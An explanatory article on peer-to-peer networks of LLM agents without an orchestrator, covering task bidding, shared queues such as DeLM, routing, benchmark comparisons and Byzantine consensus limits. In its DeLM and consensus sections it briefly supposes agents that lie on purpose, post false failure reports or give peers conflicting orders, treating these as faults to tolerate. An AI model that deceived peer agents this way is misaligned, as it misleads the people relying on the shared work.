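# Peer-to-peer networks of AI agents without a central overseer: coordination, reputation and theory of mind

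## What a network of agents without an overseer is

A peer-to-peer network of AI agents is a group of AI programs that deal with one another directly, with no manager to assign tasks, check results or settle disputes. Any order in the network comes from the messages the agents exchange, the rules they follow and the records they can all read.

Each member runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word. An LLM only produces text, but the software around it turns some of that text into action. When the model writes a request to search the web or run code, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then picks the next step. An LLM agent is a program in which a model repeats this cycle of choosing an action, using a tool and reading the result. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines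 agents more briefly in its engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Usage has not settled, though. In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, Weber (2026) points out that some authors use "agent" for anything that takes a prompt and returns an answer, while others insist on tools, planning or control over the flow of work.

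Most groups of agents have a manager, called an orchestrator. This is a central agent or program that splits a job into pieces, writes a prompt for each worker, lets the workers run (often in parallel) and merges their results. A peer-to-peer network has no orchestrator, so the agents divide the job among themselves through something like a shared board, a vote or an auction. A subagent is an agent that belongs to a larger collective, with or without an orchestrator, though in commercial products the word usually means a worker that reports back to the agent that started it. According to Weber, central control dominated in 2025. The evidence for this is thin, a set of case studies from a single software platform, but Weber also found that the coding agents of four major providers all use a main agent that delegates to subagents.

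*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* ran the same small production line with and without a supervising agent. In the orchestrated version (2026), an agent for the central conveyor belt directs six agents, one for each machine around it. The peer-to-peer version has no conveyor agent, and no other agent supervises the line. Each machine's agent has a tool for messaging other agents by name, and its instructions limit it to peers that an engineer chose beforehand. When it finishes a step, it moves the plate along and notifies the next machine.

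### Deciding, knowing and owning

"No overseer" can refer to who makes decisions, who holds information or who owns the agents. A single party may assign work and accept results, or each agent may choose for itself. Information may sit in one store or be spread across the agents' separate memories. One company may be able to reconfigure or switch off every agent, or each agent may answer to a different person. A system can be centralized in one of these respects and distributed in the others.

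Ownership gets the least attention of the three in technical papers, but it changes the problem a good deal. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) restrict their analysis in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* to organisations that control how every agent is configured and deployed. They note that agents from separate organisations may lack a common protocol or coordinated oversight, and may pursue conflicting goals.

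Anthropic's research feature is centralized in all three respects. A lead agent plans the search, starts three to five subagents, collects their findings and decides whether to search further, and the subagents cannot coordinate with one another. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, has an experimental team mode that is less centralized. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a lead still creates the tasks and may assign them, but teammates can also claim the next free task from a shared list and message each other directly.

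Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, removed the lead agent. In early 2026 he set sixteen agents to write a C compiler, a program that turns source code in the C language into machine instructions. His *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how they shared the work. An agent claims a task by writing a small text file into a common folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control system (git) forces the second to pick another. When an agent finishes, it merges its changes with everyone else's and deletes the file. After nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in computing charges, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux system. Carlini's setup still handled much of what a manager would do. All the code sat in one repository, he wrote the tests that determined what counted as progress, and he gave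 several agents standing roles, such as merging duplicate code.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) describes DeLM, a system in which the agents also do the checking. They share a task queue and a log that they can add to but not edit. Each agent works out its own checks from the original task. An agent that finds a fault in a peer's result cannot edit that result, and a published failure stays open until someone deals with it. Decision-making is about as distributed as it can be, but the information is in one place that all the agents read.

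*AgentNet* (Yang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also distributes information among its agents. Each agent keeps its own memory of past jobs and decides for itself whether to carry out a task, split it or pass it on. But the published algorithm starts each job by comparing the task with the abilities of all the agents and picking the closest match, so something has to hold a list of those abilities. Moltbook, a Reddit-style site for AI agents, is decentralized in that many people own the agents, but one website carries every post. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted about 185,000 active agents there.

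| System | Who decides | Where the information sits | Who owns the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research feature | The lead agent | Mostly with the lead agent | One company |
| Claude Code team mode | The lead and the teammates | A shared task list and direct messages | One user |
| Compiler team | Each agent, within one person's tests | One code repository | One researcher |
| DeLM | Each agent | One shared log | One operator |
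| AgentNet | Each agent, after a network-wide first match | Separate memories and a list of abilities | Several organisations, by design |
| Moltbook | Each agent | One website | Many people |

Hybrids like these are common. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classified twelve software frameworks by who coordinates the work, counting six as hybrid, three as centralised and three as distributed. It found no arrangement that was best for every task.

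### What a star and a full network lose

The shape of the connections also matters. An orchestrator and its workers form a star, in which the orchestrator has one link to each worker, so *n* agents need *n* − 1 links. In a fully connected network, every agent has a link to every other. This takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, because each of the *n* agents has *n* − 1 links and two agents share each link.

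Connecting ten agents takes 9 links if one of them serves as a hub, and 45 if every agent is linked directly to every other. For a hundred agents, the numbers are 99 and 4,950. Going from ten agents to a hundred therefore multiplies the number of direct links by 110. If each of the hundred agents sends one message to every other, they send 9,900 messages in a single round.

This is a problem for every agent, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window. In a star, it is a problem only for the manager, whose context window has to hold the state of the whole system, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). To limit this reading, peer-to-peer systems in practice leave out most links. The factory agents may contact only certain neighbours. AgentNet begins fully connected, keeps a running score of how well each pair has worked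 together, and drops links whose score falls below a threshold.

If a star network of ten agents loses an outer agent, it keeps 8 of its 9 links and has one fewer worker. If it loses the central agent, it has no links, and nine working agents cannot reach one another. A full network of ten loses 9 of its 45 links whichever agent drops out, and the other 36 still connect every remaining pair. It also loses the missing agent's unfinished work, and no agent is responsible for noticing that.

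This arithmetic covers agents that go silent, and it is a poor guide to agents that keep sending messages but are wrong. In a star, a worker's bad answer reaches only the orchestrator, which has a chance to discard it, whereas in a full network the same answer can go straight to nine other agents. A bad decision by the orchestrator affects every worker, and the workers are poorly placed to catch it because, as Reid and colleagues point out, they generally do not see the whole task. The diagram of links can also leave out a component that every agent depends on. Any one of Carlini's sixteen agents could crash without stopping the rest, but all of them depended on the repository.

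### Why anyone builds them

People who build such networks give four main reasons: speed, robustness, privacy and the fact that the agents have different owners.

Speed is probably the weakest reason to do without an overseer. Anthropic reports that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, with an orchestrator in charge throughout. But Anthropic's lead agent waits for each batch of subagents to finish before it does anything more, so one slow search can hold up the entire system. Peers that pick their own next tasks can avoid that wait.

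One argument for doing without a central controller is robustness. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, compare agents to the devices in an ad-hoc network, which communicate without central control and may join, leave or misbehave at any time. They argue that if an attacker takes over a central controller, the whole network may collapse with no good way to recover. They add that the number of choices a controller faces grows combinatorially as agents join. Their own design still depends partly on a single agent, which delivers the final answer.

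Privacy matters most between institutions. Companies, laboratories and government agencies hold data that they cannot or will not give to a common controller, and Yang and colleagues propose that each agent keep its knowledge local and share only what a task requires. The privacy comes from keeping information distributed among the agents. Removing the orchestrator is not enough, because DeLM has no orchestrator and every agent can still read each published finding in its log.

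Different ownership is the hardest reason to design around. A faster orchestrator would help with speed and a backup would help with robustness, but neither gives anyone authority over agents that belong to someone else. The owners could agree on a neutral coordinator. If they haven't, their agents have to find one another, judge one another's reliability and do business with no earlier relationship, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes.

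This already happens in open agent markets, for example. Many of them use x402, a payment protocol. An agent requests data or a service, the seller's server replies with a price, and the agent signs a payment in a digital currency pegged to the dollar. An intermediary, called a facilitator, then records the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger, and covers the fee. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.64 million such payments in thirty days on one blockchain, Base, between 16,892 buyers and 84,314 sellers. The payments totaled $639,049, or about five and a half cents each.

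However, those buyers and sellers are ledger addresses, and one party can control thousands of them. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced the source and destination of the money in 136.7 million payments on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They classed 21% as fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money only went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside clusters of linked wallets. Some of those clusters may be honest, such as a company managing its customers' wallets, but payments within them are not evidence of trade between independent agents. Of the $44.1 million that changed hands, between $188,000 and $20.3 million could be independent trade. Although anyone may join this market, the payments centre on a few operators, and a single facilitator handles most of the traffic.

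### Ten agents and one report

Suppose ten people each own an agent and want the ten agents to write and check a long technical report together. The agents run on different models and have different budgets and private data. Each agent can message any other directly, which makes 45 links, and all of them can read and write to a folder that serves as their shared record. No agent can give another an order. An owner can withdraw their own agent at any time but cannot switch off anyone else's.

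The agents have to settle who does what, or two of them may write the chapter on costs while nobody writes the appendix. Carlini's agents had an extreme form of this problem when they moved from hundreds of separate tests to compiling the Linux kernel, which was in effect one big task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents got no further than one would have. They made progress again after Carlini built a new test that split the job into parts, but the ten report-writers have no overseer to do this for them.

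They also have to work out whom to trust. Suppose one agent reports that it has recalculated every figure in chapter four. It may have done so correctly, made a mistake, or never opened the file. The others can repeat the work, which loses the benefit of dividing it, or accept the report without checking. The agent's conduct on earlier jobs could help them decide, provided that somebody kept a record of it and the agent has not changed its name since.

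Each agent has to guess what the others will do. Suppose one agent is writing a report's summary and needs the results from chapter three. It can wait for them or start with its own estimate, and waiting makes sense only if chapter three is on its way. But the agent writing chapter three may be waiting for the summary, to find out how much detail the report needs. If either agent guessed that the other was waiting, it could start first.

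## How peers divide work without a manager

The ten report-writers could bid for chapters, claim them from a shared list, or pass each one to whichever peer seems best suited to it. Before a step they cannot undo, such as sending the finished report to a client, they could stop and decide together. A single network can combine these methods.

### Bidding for a task

Bidding has the longest history. In 1980 the computer scientist Reid Smith published the contract net, a set of rules for computers that solve a problem together. An agent with a task to hand out announces it with a description, the conditions for bidding and a deadline. Agents that are free and able to do the task send bids. The announcer picks a winner, which does the work and reports the result. The winner may also split the task and announce the pieces, so an agent can be the manager in one contract and the contractor in another.

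Suppose the agent writing the chapter on costs needs electricity prices for six countries by noon and announces this to its peers. One peer offers to find them by ten o'clock for two dollars, another by eleven for fifty cents, and the agent takes the cheaper offer.

The announcer sees only the bids, so it can award the contract to an agent that overrates itself. Tasks also go out one at a time, so the best agent for a hard task may already be busy with an easy one. Bidding also requires many messages. Among ten agents, each announcement goes to nine peers and can draw nine bids, so handing out a hundred tasks can take 1,800 messages, not counting the awards.

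*Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (2011) describes a market of software agents that performed as well as a central controller with access to all the information. But conventional software can calculate what a resource is worth to it, while an LLM agent has to guess how well it would do a task.

### Teaching agents when to bid

Agents can learn to guess better which of them should act. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, trained three agents to make an iron pickaxe in the video game Minecraft. Each agent had its own small model. The Logger specialised in gathering wood, the Miner in mining and the Smith in crafting. At every turn, each agent bid a number from 0 to 1, and the highest bidder acted. A random draw settled ties, and nobody acted if everyone bid 0.

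The bids also determine how credit for a reward is divided. An agent that wins a turn with a bid of *b* keeps a share 1 − *b* of the credit that reaches it, and the rest goes to the agent that acted just before. The credit that reaches the agent at turn *t* is *v*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *b*ₜ₊₁*v*ₜ₊₁, where *r*ₜ is the reward from the game at that turn, and the agent keeps (1 − *b*ₜ)*v*ₜ.

Suppose the Logger wins the first turn with a bid of 0.5, the Miner wins the second with 0.4 and the Smith wins the third with 0.8. The Smith's action then earns 10 points. The Smith keeps 2 and passes back 8. The Miner keeps 4.8 of those and passes back 3.2, of which the Logger keeps 1.6. The remaining 1.6 disappears because no agent acted before the Logger. So the Logger gets some credit for the wood, even though gathering it earned nothing at the time. The higher an agent bids, the less credit it keeps, and an agent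 that always bids 1 keeps none and so has nothing to learn from.

The agents learn how to act from credit, and when to bid from replayed turns. The training program takes a turn that at least two agents bid for, restores the game to that moment, and has the winner bid again, up to three times, until its bid falls below the runner-up's. The runner-up then acts and the game continues to the end. Training makes the lower bid more likely if this version earns more than the original, and the higher bid more likely if it earns less.

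Before this training, the Logger still took about 80% of the turns at the 120th decision, by which point a team should need less wood. After the training, the Logger took 45%, and the Miner's share rose from 10% to 40%.

Xu and colleagues then kept the agents' trained actions and changed only the method of choosing who acts. With learned bidding, the agents earned an average reward of 41.5 over 32 game worlds. They earned 25.4 with Graph-of-Agents, another coordination method, 23.8 with a fixed rotation and 20.9 with AgentNet's method. The standard errors are four to six points, so the lead of learned bidding is probably real, but the order of the other three means little. Agents with trained actions but untrained bids earned 27.2, hardly more than with the other methods, so the auction alone does not explain the lead.

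Agents trained this way can organise their work without a manager, but their training still needs a central program that can return the environment to an earlier state and score the result for the whole team. A company can run such a program on its own agents, but this would be much harder for ten owners who won't share their models.

### Claiming tasks from a shared queue

Agents can take tasks from a list instead of negotiating. This is a form of stigmergy, coordination through traces left in a shared environment rather than direct messages. Ants do it with scent trails, and Carlini's agents did it with their task files. *CodeCRDT* (2025) lists forerunners in computing including Hearsay-II, a program whose parts worked from a common "blackboard", and Linda, a 1985 system in which programs shared a memory. To handle simultaneous writes, Linda used locks, and blackboard systems used a central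 process to order the changes.

Agents can coordinate like this without knowing that other agents are present. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a scratch space that looked private but was shared by all four. Two of the agents held complementary halves of one computation, and no prompt mentioned other agents. Whenever the joint computation succeeded, it did so through the shared scratch space.

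In DeLM, from Stanford, agents divide work through a shared queue. They start with the original task, an empty log and a few general preparation tasks in the queue. The first agent to start reserves part of the work for itself and posts other parts for its peers, or explains why the work cannot be split yet. After that, any agent can add or claim an item. The queue shows which agent holds each item and whether that agent is still running.

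The ten report-writers might use it like this. Ana's agent starts first. It reserves the introduction and posts the other chapters, listing what data each one needs and what other chapters need from it. Ben's agent and Chloe's agent both try to claim chapter four, and the first claim wins. If Ben's agent was first, Chloe's agent gets a refusal that names the owner, and it claims chapter five instead. To prevent any agent from reserving half the report, each may hold only one unfinished claim.

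The lock protects an item on the list, but it doesn't detect when another item covers the same work. If Chloe's agent had posted a new item called "What the plant will cost", the software would have accepted it alongside "Chapter four: costs", because DeLM treats two titles as the same only if they match apart from capitals and spacing. The agents have to spot the overlap themselves, and sometimes they do. In one run described in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, two agents began tuning the same five measurements of an optical device. One then read the other's entry, stopped its own search and went back to a different part of the design.

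Now suppose Ben's agent posts a finding, labelled FACT, that the supplier's prices are in euros, and three other agents convert their figures. Dana's agent then opens the supplier's file and sees that the prices are in dollars. It cannot delete the false entry, so it posts a new one, labelled FAIL, with the evidence, and a correction follows. Every agent must read the log before it submits and deal with any open failure that affects its work, so the three agents redo their figures.

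This works because Dana's agent happened to look. Under DeLM's instructions, agents can't create separate jobs for checking or review, and they may reuse a peer's result without repeating the test. An agent is supposed to check its own finished work against the original task, but if the task doesn't mention currency, a well-presented mistake could reach every chapter. DeLM also has no defence against a member that lies on purpose, so an agent could post a false FAIL and send the others to fix something that isn't broken.

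The queue does help the two agents from the end of the last section that were waiting for each other. DeLM tells agents to publish a partial result as soon as a peer could use it. An agent that still lacks something does other work first, and when it has none left, it waits at most 25 seconds before checking again. If the agent that claimed chapter three has stopped running, its claim stays on the list, but any agent that needs the chapter may write it.

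Some designs also do without the queue. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system in which up to 128 agents search for information and publish what they find to a shared store, with no assigned jobs. An agent that fails at every step publishes nothing, so the group loses only what that agent would have contributed. Agents can be absent for four steps out of five and pick up the group's progress when they return. This suits a search, where any agent's find is useful. It suits a report less well, because a report needs all its parts, and without a queue no agent has to write the dull ones, such as an appendix.

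### Passing a task to the best peer

With local routing, an agent that receives a task either does it or forwards it to the peer it judges best. The input is a task plus whatever the agent knows about its peers, and the output is a path through the network.

In AgentNet, each agent looks up similar past tasks in its own memory when deciding what to do. An agent that has handled statistics tasks can use those as examples, so it does better at the next one and receives more of them. Yang and colleagues arrange the agents in a directed acyclic graph, a network whose one-way links never form a loop, so the agents cannot pass a task around forever.

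Li and colleagues get a similar result by matching text. Every agent publishes a short description of what it can handle, such as "Python expert". When an agent finishes a message, a broker inside the agent compares it with the other agents' descriptions and picks one or more recipients. The broker can do this by computing a quick score for similarity of meaning or by using a language model. Agents can rewrite their descriptions as the work goes on. The process ends when the active agents signal that they have finished or when it reaches a fixed limit on steps.

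Among the report-writers, a draft full of regression tables would go to the agent that describes itself as a statistician, whether or not it can read them. Each broker also needs an up-to-date list of every agent's description to search. Routing by past success favors agents that did well early, perhaps by luck. They get more work and more practice, while a better newcomer has no record to show.

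Peers can divide work by comparing their actual answers. In *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2026), all the agents answer first and then assess one another's contributions. Information then flows from the strongest contributors to the rest. The gains were largest with weak models. The drawback is that every agent does the whole task before the agents divide any work.

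The evidence for AgentNet is mixed. According to *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), it was more accurate than centralized teams on mathematics, logic questions and calls to software functions. But in the Minecraft test, it did no better than letting the agents take turns.

### Deciding together before an irreversible step

Most of an agent's actions are harmless to repeat or abandon. Ten agents can each read the same web page without causing a problem, but they should not each send the client a report. This could happen in DeLM, because each of its agents assembles a complete answer of its own.

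*CoAct*, a 2026 design, separates the two kinds of action. Agents use a tool freely if it changes nothing outside themselves, and they write short notes on what matters to a shared memory. Before any action that changes a shared or public environment, they stop and choose the action jointly. Each agent's notes go in, and a single action comes out. (How a group with mistaken or dishonest members can choose well is the subject of the next section.)

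CoAct did better than a single agent, parallel agents that did not communicate, and agents that talked without structure. The tests covered mathematics, web research, financial analysis and helping users with their accounts and requests. Using larger teams or stronger models did not always improve results.

Joint commitment depends on how well agents distinguish actions they can take alone from those that need the group's agreement. An agent that treats a paid database query as simple reading can spend everyone's money without asking. Stopping to agree also takes time, because the group has to wait for its slowest member or decide without it. And if all ten agents have read the same false entry about euros, they will probably agree to send the wrong report.

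### How DeLM did against orchestrated teams

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* compares DeLM with two kinds of orchestrated team. One is the built-in subagents of commercial coding tools, OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-6 Astra) and Claude Code (with Claude Opus 5.5). The other is AOrchestra, a research system in which a main agent creates specialised subagents. The paper tests them on ten tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents work at a live command line, and ten from DeepSWE v1.1, a set of long programming jobs in existing code. It reports averages over three runs, along with the total cost per task.

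| Test and model | One agent | Built-in subagents | AOrchestra | DeLM, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench, GPT-6 Astra | 71.7%, $9.01 | 71.7%, $25.80 | 70.0%, $11.94 | 85.0%, $13.65 |
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7%, $20.31 | 80.0%, $30.88 | 76.7%, $24.22 | 93.3%, $17.91 |
| DeepSWE, GPT-6 Astra | 88.3%, $9.40 | 90.0%, $24.97 | 83.3%, $10.74 | 98.3%, $16.83 |
| DeepSWE, Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.7%, $12.01 | 50.0%, $19.83 | 73.3%, $12.11 | 88.3%, $12.15 |

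DeLM was the most accurate in all four rows and always cheaper than the built-in subagents, though AOrchestra cost less than DeLM with GPT-6 Astra. DeLM finished 1.25 to 2.02 times as fast as one agent. With four agents it was faster still, but its accuracy on Terminal-Bench fell by three or four points. Each agent built less of its own answer and took more from its peers, so a defect in one shared piece could spoil several answers.

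These are small tests, and on Terminal-Bench with GPT-6 Astra, DeLM's lead of 13 points is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The tasks were also deliberately long, taking a single Codex agent at least ten minutes each on DeepSWE and at least fifteen on Terminal-Bench. On short tasks, one agent often finishes before coordination can help. A software setting partly explains the 50% for Claude Code's subagents. The main agent often held back its final answer while it waited for subagents, and the program shut them down after ten minutes of waiting.

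The researchers removed one feature at a time from the two-agent version to find out which ones mattered. Without the display of who was doing what, the pair was slower than a single agent, at 0.87 times its speed with GPT-6 Astra and 0.82 times with Claude Opus 5.5. Agents claimed overlapping work and found out too late. Replacing the log with direct messages, or holding results back until a task was complete, also slowed the pair to roughly the speed of one agent. Coordination therefore accounts for the gain in speed, but for less of the gain in accuracy, since no single removal reduced the pair's accuracy lead of 12 or 13 points by more than 3.3 points.

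The log also has a weakness, because notes in plain language are a poor way to add things up. On OOLONG, a test that requires exact counting over many records, DeLM scored 53.3%, while a centralized system that processes the records with code scored 56.0%. A combination of the two systems scored 64.0%.

### Comparisons under equal conditions

The broadest controlled comparison is less favorable to peers. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5 nano to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Every design had the same tools and the same total budget of reasoning tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so a team of four had to share what a lone agent could use by itself.

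The independent agents never communicated, and a program joined their answers. The decentralized agents had no task queue, and they all debated one another in rounds until they reached a consensus. The centralized agents reported to an orchestrator that checked and combined their work. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | One agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
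| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | about 56% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | about 21% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 33.2% | 28.2% |

In a sixth test, on command-line tasks, an orchestrator lowered the success rate from 34.4% to 27.8%.

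Peers and orchestrated teams never differ by more than about five points in this table, but the tasks differ greatly. In financial analysis, one agent can read the regulatory filings while another reads the news, and any kind of team beats a single agent. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps that must be done in order. The orchestrated teams split this into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, although only the crafting was necessary, and their communication used up the budget that a single agent used for the task itself.

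Orchestrators caught more mistakes. Agents contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases under an orchestrator, 11.5% among debating peers and 16.8% in independent teams. The rates for omitting something established earlier were 8.3%, 11.2% and 24.1%, respectively. Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 4.4-fold under an orchestrator, 7.8-fold among peers and 17.2-fold in independent teams. These multiples estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent did. In the simulations and tests of *From Spark to Fire* (2026), however, errors spread very quickly through a hub and built up more slowly among peers.

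Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the tasks. DeLM is an exception, since it added ten points or more to single-agent baselines of between 72% and 88%. A bigger budget can't be the whole explanation, because with Claude Opus 5.5 the two DeLM agents cost about the same as one agent or less. The gain more likely comes from the length of the tasks and from DeLM's agents dividing the work, whereas the debating agents mostly discuss it.

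Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule in about 7,950 simulated conversations with airline, shop and telephone customers. With the customer simulator held fixed, an orchestrated team did worse than one agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other, scoring 28 points lower on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain, the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. The team was handicapped because its planner never saw the descriptions of the tools another agent would use. The study had no peer-to-peer team, so it is evidence against the rule and against orchestrators for customer service, but not evidence for peers. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also found that one agent did better than a team on questions that take several linked steps, when both had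 the same thinking budget.

The closest test of self-assigned work is in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026). Teams of up to five agents wrote programs made of twenty small parts, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 as the model. In one experiment the researchers assigned the parts beforehand, and in the other the agents claimed parts themselves and messaged one another.

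How much faster a team could work depended on how many parts had to wait for others. Amdahl's law puts the greatest possible speedup with *s* workers at 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), where *p* is the share of the work that can run in parallel. For five agents, this gives a limit of 3.6 times the speed of one when *p* is 0.9, 1.7 times when it is 0.5 and 1.2 times when it is 0.2. The teams with assigned parts broadly followed this pattern, though their speedups were usually somewhat below the limit.

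The teams that organised themselves did much worse than those with assigned parts. Their median speedup was 0.88, making them slower than one agent, while the other teams reached 1.36. They failed a median of 19 tests, compared with 4. Agents overwrote one another's files, sometimes at the same moment, and started on parts before the ones they depended on were ready. However, when an agent was slow, others could take over the remaining work, so the typical wait for the slowest member was 1.42 seconds instead of 2.64.

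This comparison puts the peers at a disadvantage. The other teams received a correct division of the work from people who knew in advance which parts depended on which, whereas a real orchestrator has to work that out and can get it wrong. Nothing stopped two peers from writing to the same file, either, while DeLM gives each agent its own copy and refuses to overwrite changes it can't account for. Mieczkowski and colleagues show how badly self-assignment can go without such safeguards, and DeLM's results suggest that the safeguards prevent much of the damage. Neither study compares a queue with proper locks to an AI orchestrator on the same budget, which would settle which of the two works better.

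### Which tasks suit which arrangement

A task whose steps must come in a fixed order belongs with one agent. On present evidence, so does a conversation with one customer, because if several agents shared it, only one could talk at a time, and it would have to pass everything it learned to the others.

If the parts of a task are separate and someone knows them in advance, assigning them takes less work than letting agents divide them up. An orchestrator makes sense here, particularly when a mistake would be serious and one agent can check everything. But in financial analysis an orchestrator outscored peers by only two points, so owners who cannot agree on one lose little by going without.

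A shared queue seems best for long jobs whose parts are discovered along the way or take unpredictable amounts of time. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from programming, where agents can test a peer's work. Broad searches also suit peers, though the gain is smaller. Bidding and routing make most sense when agents differ in skills or private data, since there is little point in finding the best agent if they all run the same model with the same files.

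A report contains several of these tasks. The ten agents could take the chapters from a queue, since most chapters can be written separately. They could give the statistics to an agent with a good record in that work. The summary depends on every chapter, so one agent should write it after the others have posted their main results. All ten should agree on a single version before anyone sends it.

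## How peers agree on one answer when some are wrong or dishonest

When all honest agents settle on the same value, such as a single version of the report, computer scientists say they have reached consensus. This is easy if every agent works and every message arrives on time. But an agent may crash, or it may be Byzantine, meaning it can fail in any way, including by telling different peers different things. A bug can cause Byzantine behavior as well as malice can.

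### Why three agents cannot tolerate one liar

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes a puzzle in which generals around a city must all attack or all retreat, although some of them are traitors. When one general sends an order, all the loyal receivers must act on the same order, and if the sender is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

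Suppose Ana's agent tells the agents of two other report-writers, Ben and Chloe, either to send the report or to hold it, and those two agents then tell each other what they heard. Ben's agent hears "send", but Chloe's agent reports hearing "hold". Either Chloe's agent is lying about an honest order, or Ana's agent gave two different orders. Ben's agent can't tell which, because it receives the same messages in both cases. It has to obey "send", because Ana's agent may be the honest one. By the same reasoning, Chloe's agent has to obey whatever it heard from Ana's agent. So if Ana's agent is the liar, one honest agent sends the report and the other holds it. More rounds of messages don't help, because a liar can keep its story consistent.

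A fourth agent solves the problem. Each of the three receivers passes on the order it heard, and each acts on the majority. If one receiver lies, the other two still see two true copies against one false one. If Ana's agent lies, the three honest receivers all end up with the same three orders and so reach the same result. (If there is no majority, they all fall back on a default, such as "hold".)

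In general, *n* agents can tolerate *f* Byzantine ones only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. If 3*f* agents were enough, three agents could each simulate *f* of them and so tolerate one liar, which is impossible. Ten agents can therefore tolerate three liars, but the original method takes many messages because the receivers relay what they heard, then relay one another's relays, and so on. With three possible liars among the ten, a single order takes 9 + 72 + 504 + 3,024 = 3,609 messages.

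Digital signatures make this easier. If nobody can forge a signature, Chloe's agent cannot invent an order from Ana's agent, and if Ana's agent signs both "send" and "hold", the other two can show each other the conflicting orders. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) showed that 2*f* + 1 agents are enough with signatures, so ten agents could tolerate four liars. All these limits assume that each agent has one identity, and they fail if one owner can enter fifty agents under different names.

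### When an agent goes silent

The Byzantine generals can tell when a message is missing, but on a real network a message may just be late. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that if delays have no limit, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement when even one agent may crash. This holds even if no agent lies and every message to a working agent eventually arrives.

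Agents can't tell a slow peer from one that has crashed. Suppose five of ten agents have voted for version A of the report and four for version B, and the tenth hasn't replied. If it has crashed, the others could wait forever. But if they go ahead without it and it was only slow, it may already have acted on a different count.

Fischer and colleagues first show that some starting position leaves the outcome open. They line up the possible starting positions from "everyone prefers A" to "everyone prefers B", changing one agent's preference at a time. If every position had a fixed outcome, the outcome would switch somewhere between two neighbours that differ in only one agent's preference. But if that agent crashes at once, the others cannot tell the two positions apart and must reach the same outcome in both, so at least one of the two must be open. They then show that, whichever message is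 due next, some order of events delivers it and still leaves the outcome open. Repeating this step forever delivers every message without any agent ever deciding.

Such bad timing is unlikely, and designers can either assume a maximum delay and treat any agent that takes longer as crashed, or have agents make random choices so that the probability of never deciding is zero. A maximum delay is hard to choose for LLM agents, since one may answer in seconds while another works for twenty minutes. A short deadline excludes slow but honest agents, and a long one lets one crashed agent delay the other nine.

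### Work that needs no agreement

Some tasks avoid this problem because they need no coordination. Under the CALM theorem (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity"), set out in *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019), a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that new information can add to its conclusions but never overturn them.

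The report's bibliography is an example of this. Each agent adds the sources it used and copies any entries it lacks from its peers. Entries may arrive late, twice or in any order, but once every agent has received them all, they all have the same list.

Deleting things, however, requires coordination. Suppose Ben's agent wants to remove an old price table because no chapter uses it. Chloe's agent could cite the table at any moment, so Ben's agent has to check with everyone and make sure that nobody adds a reference in the meantime. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (2025) gives the general form of this problem, distributed garbage collection, as a case that needs coordination. Sending the report needs it too, because the sender has to be sure that no objection is still on its way.

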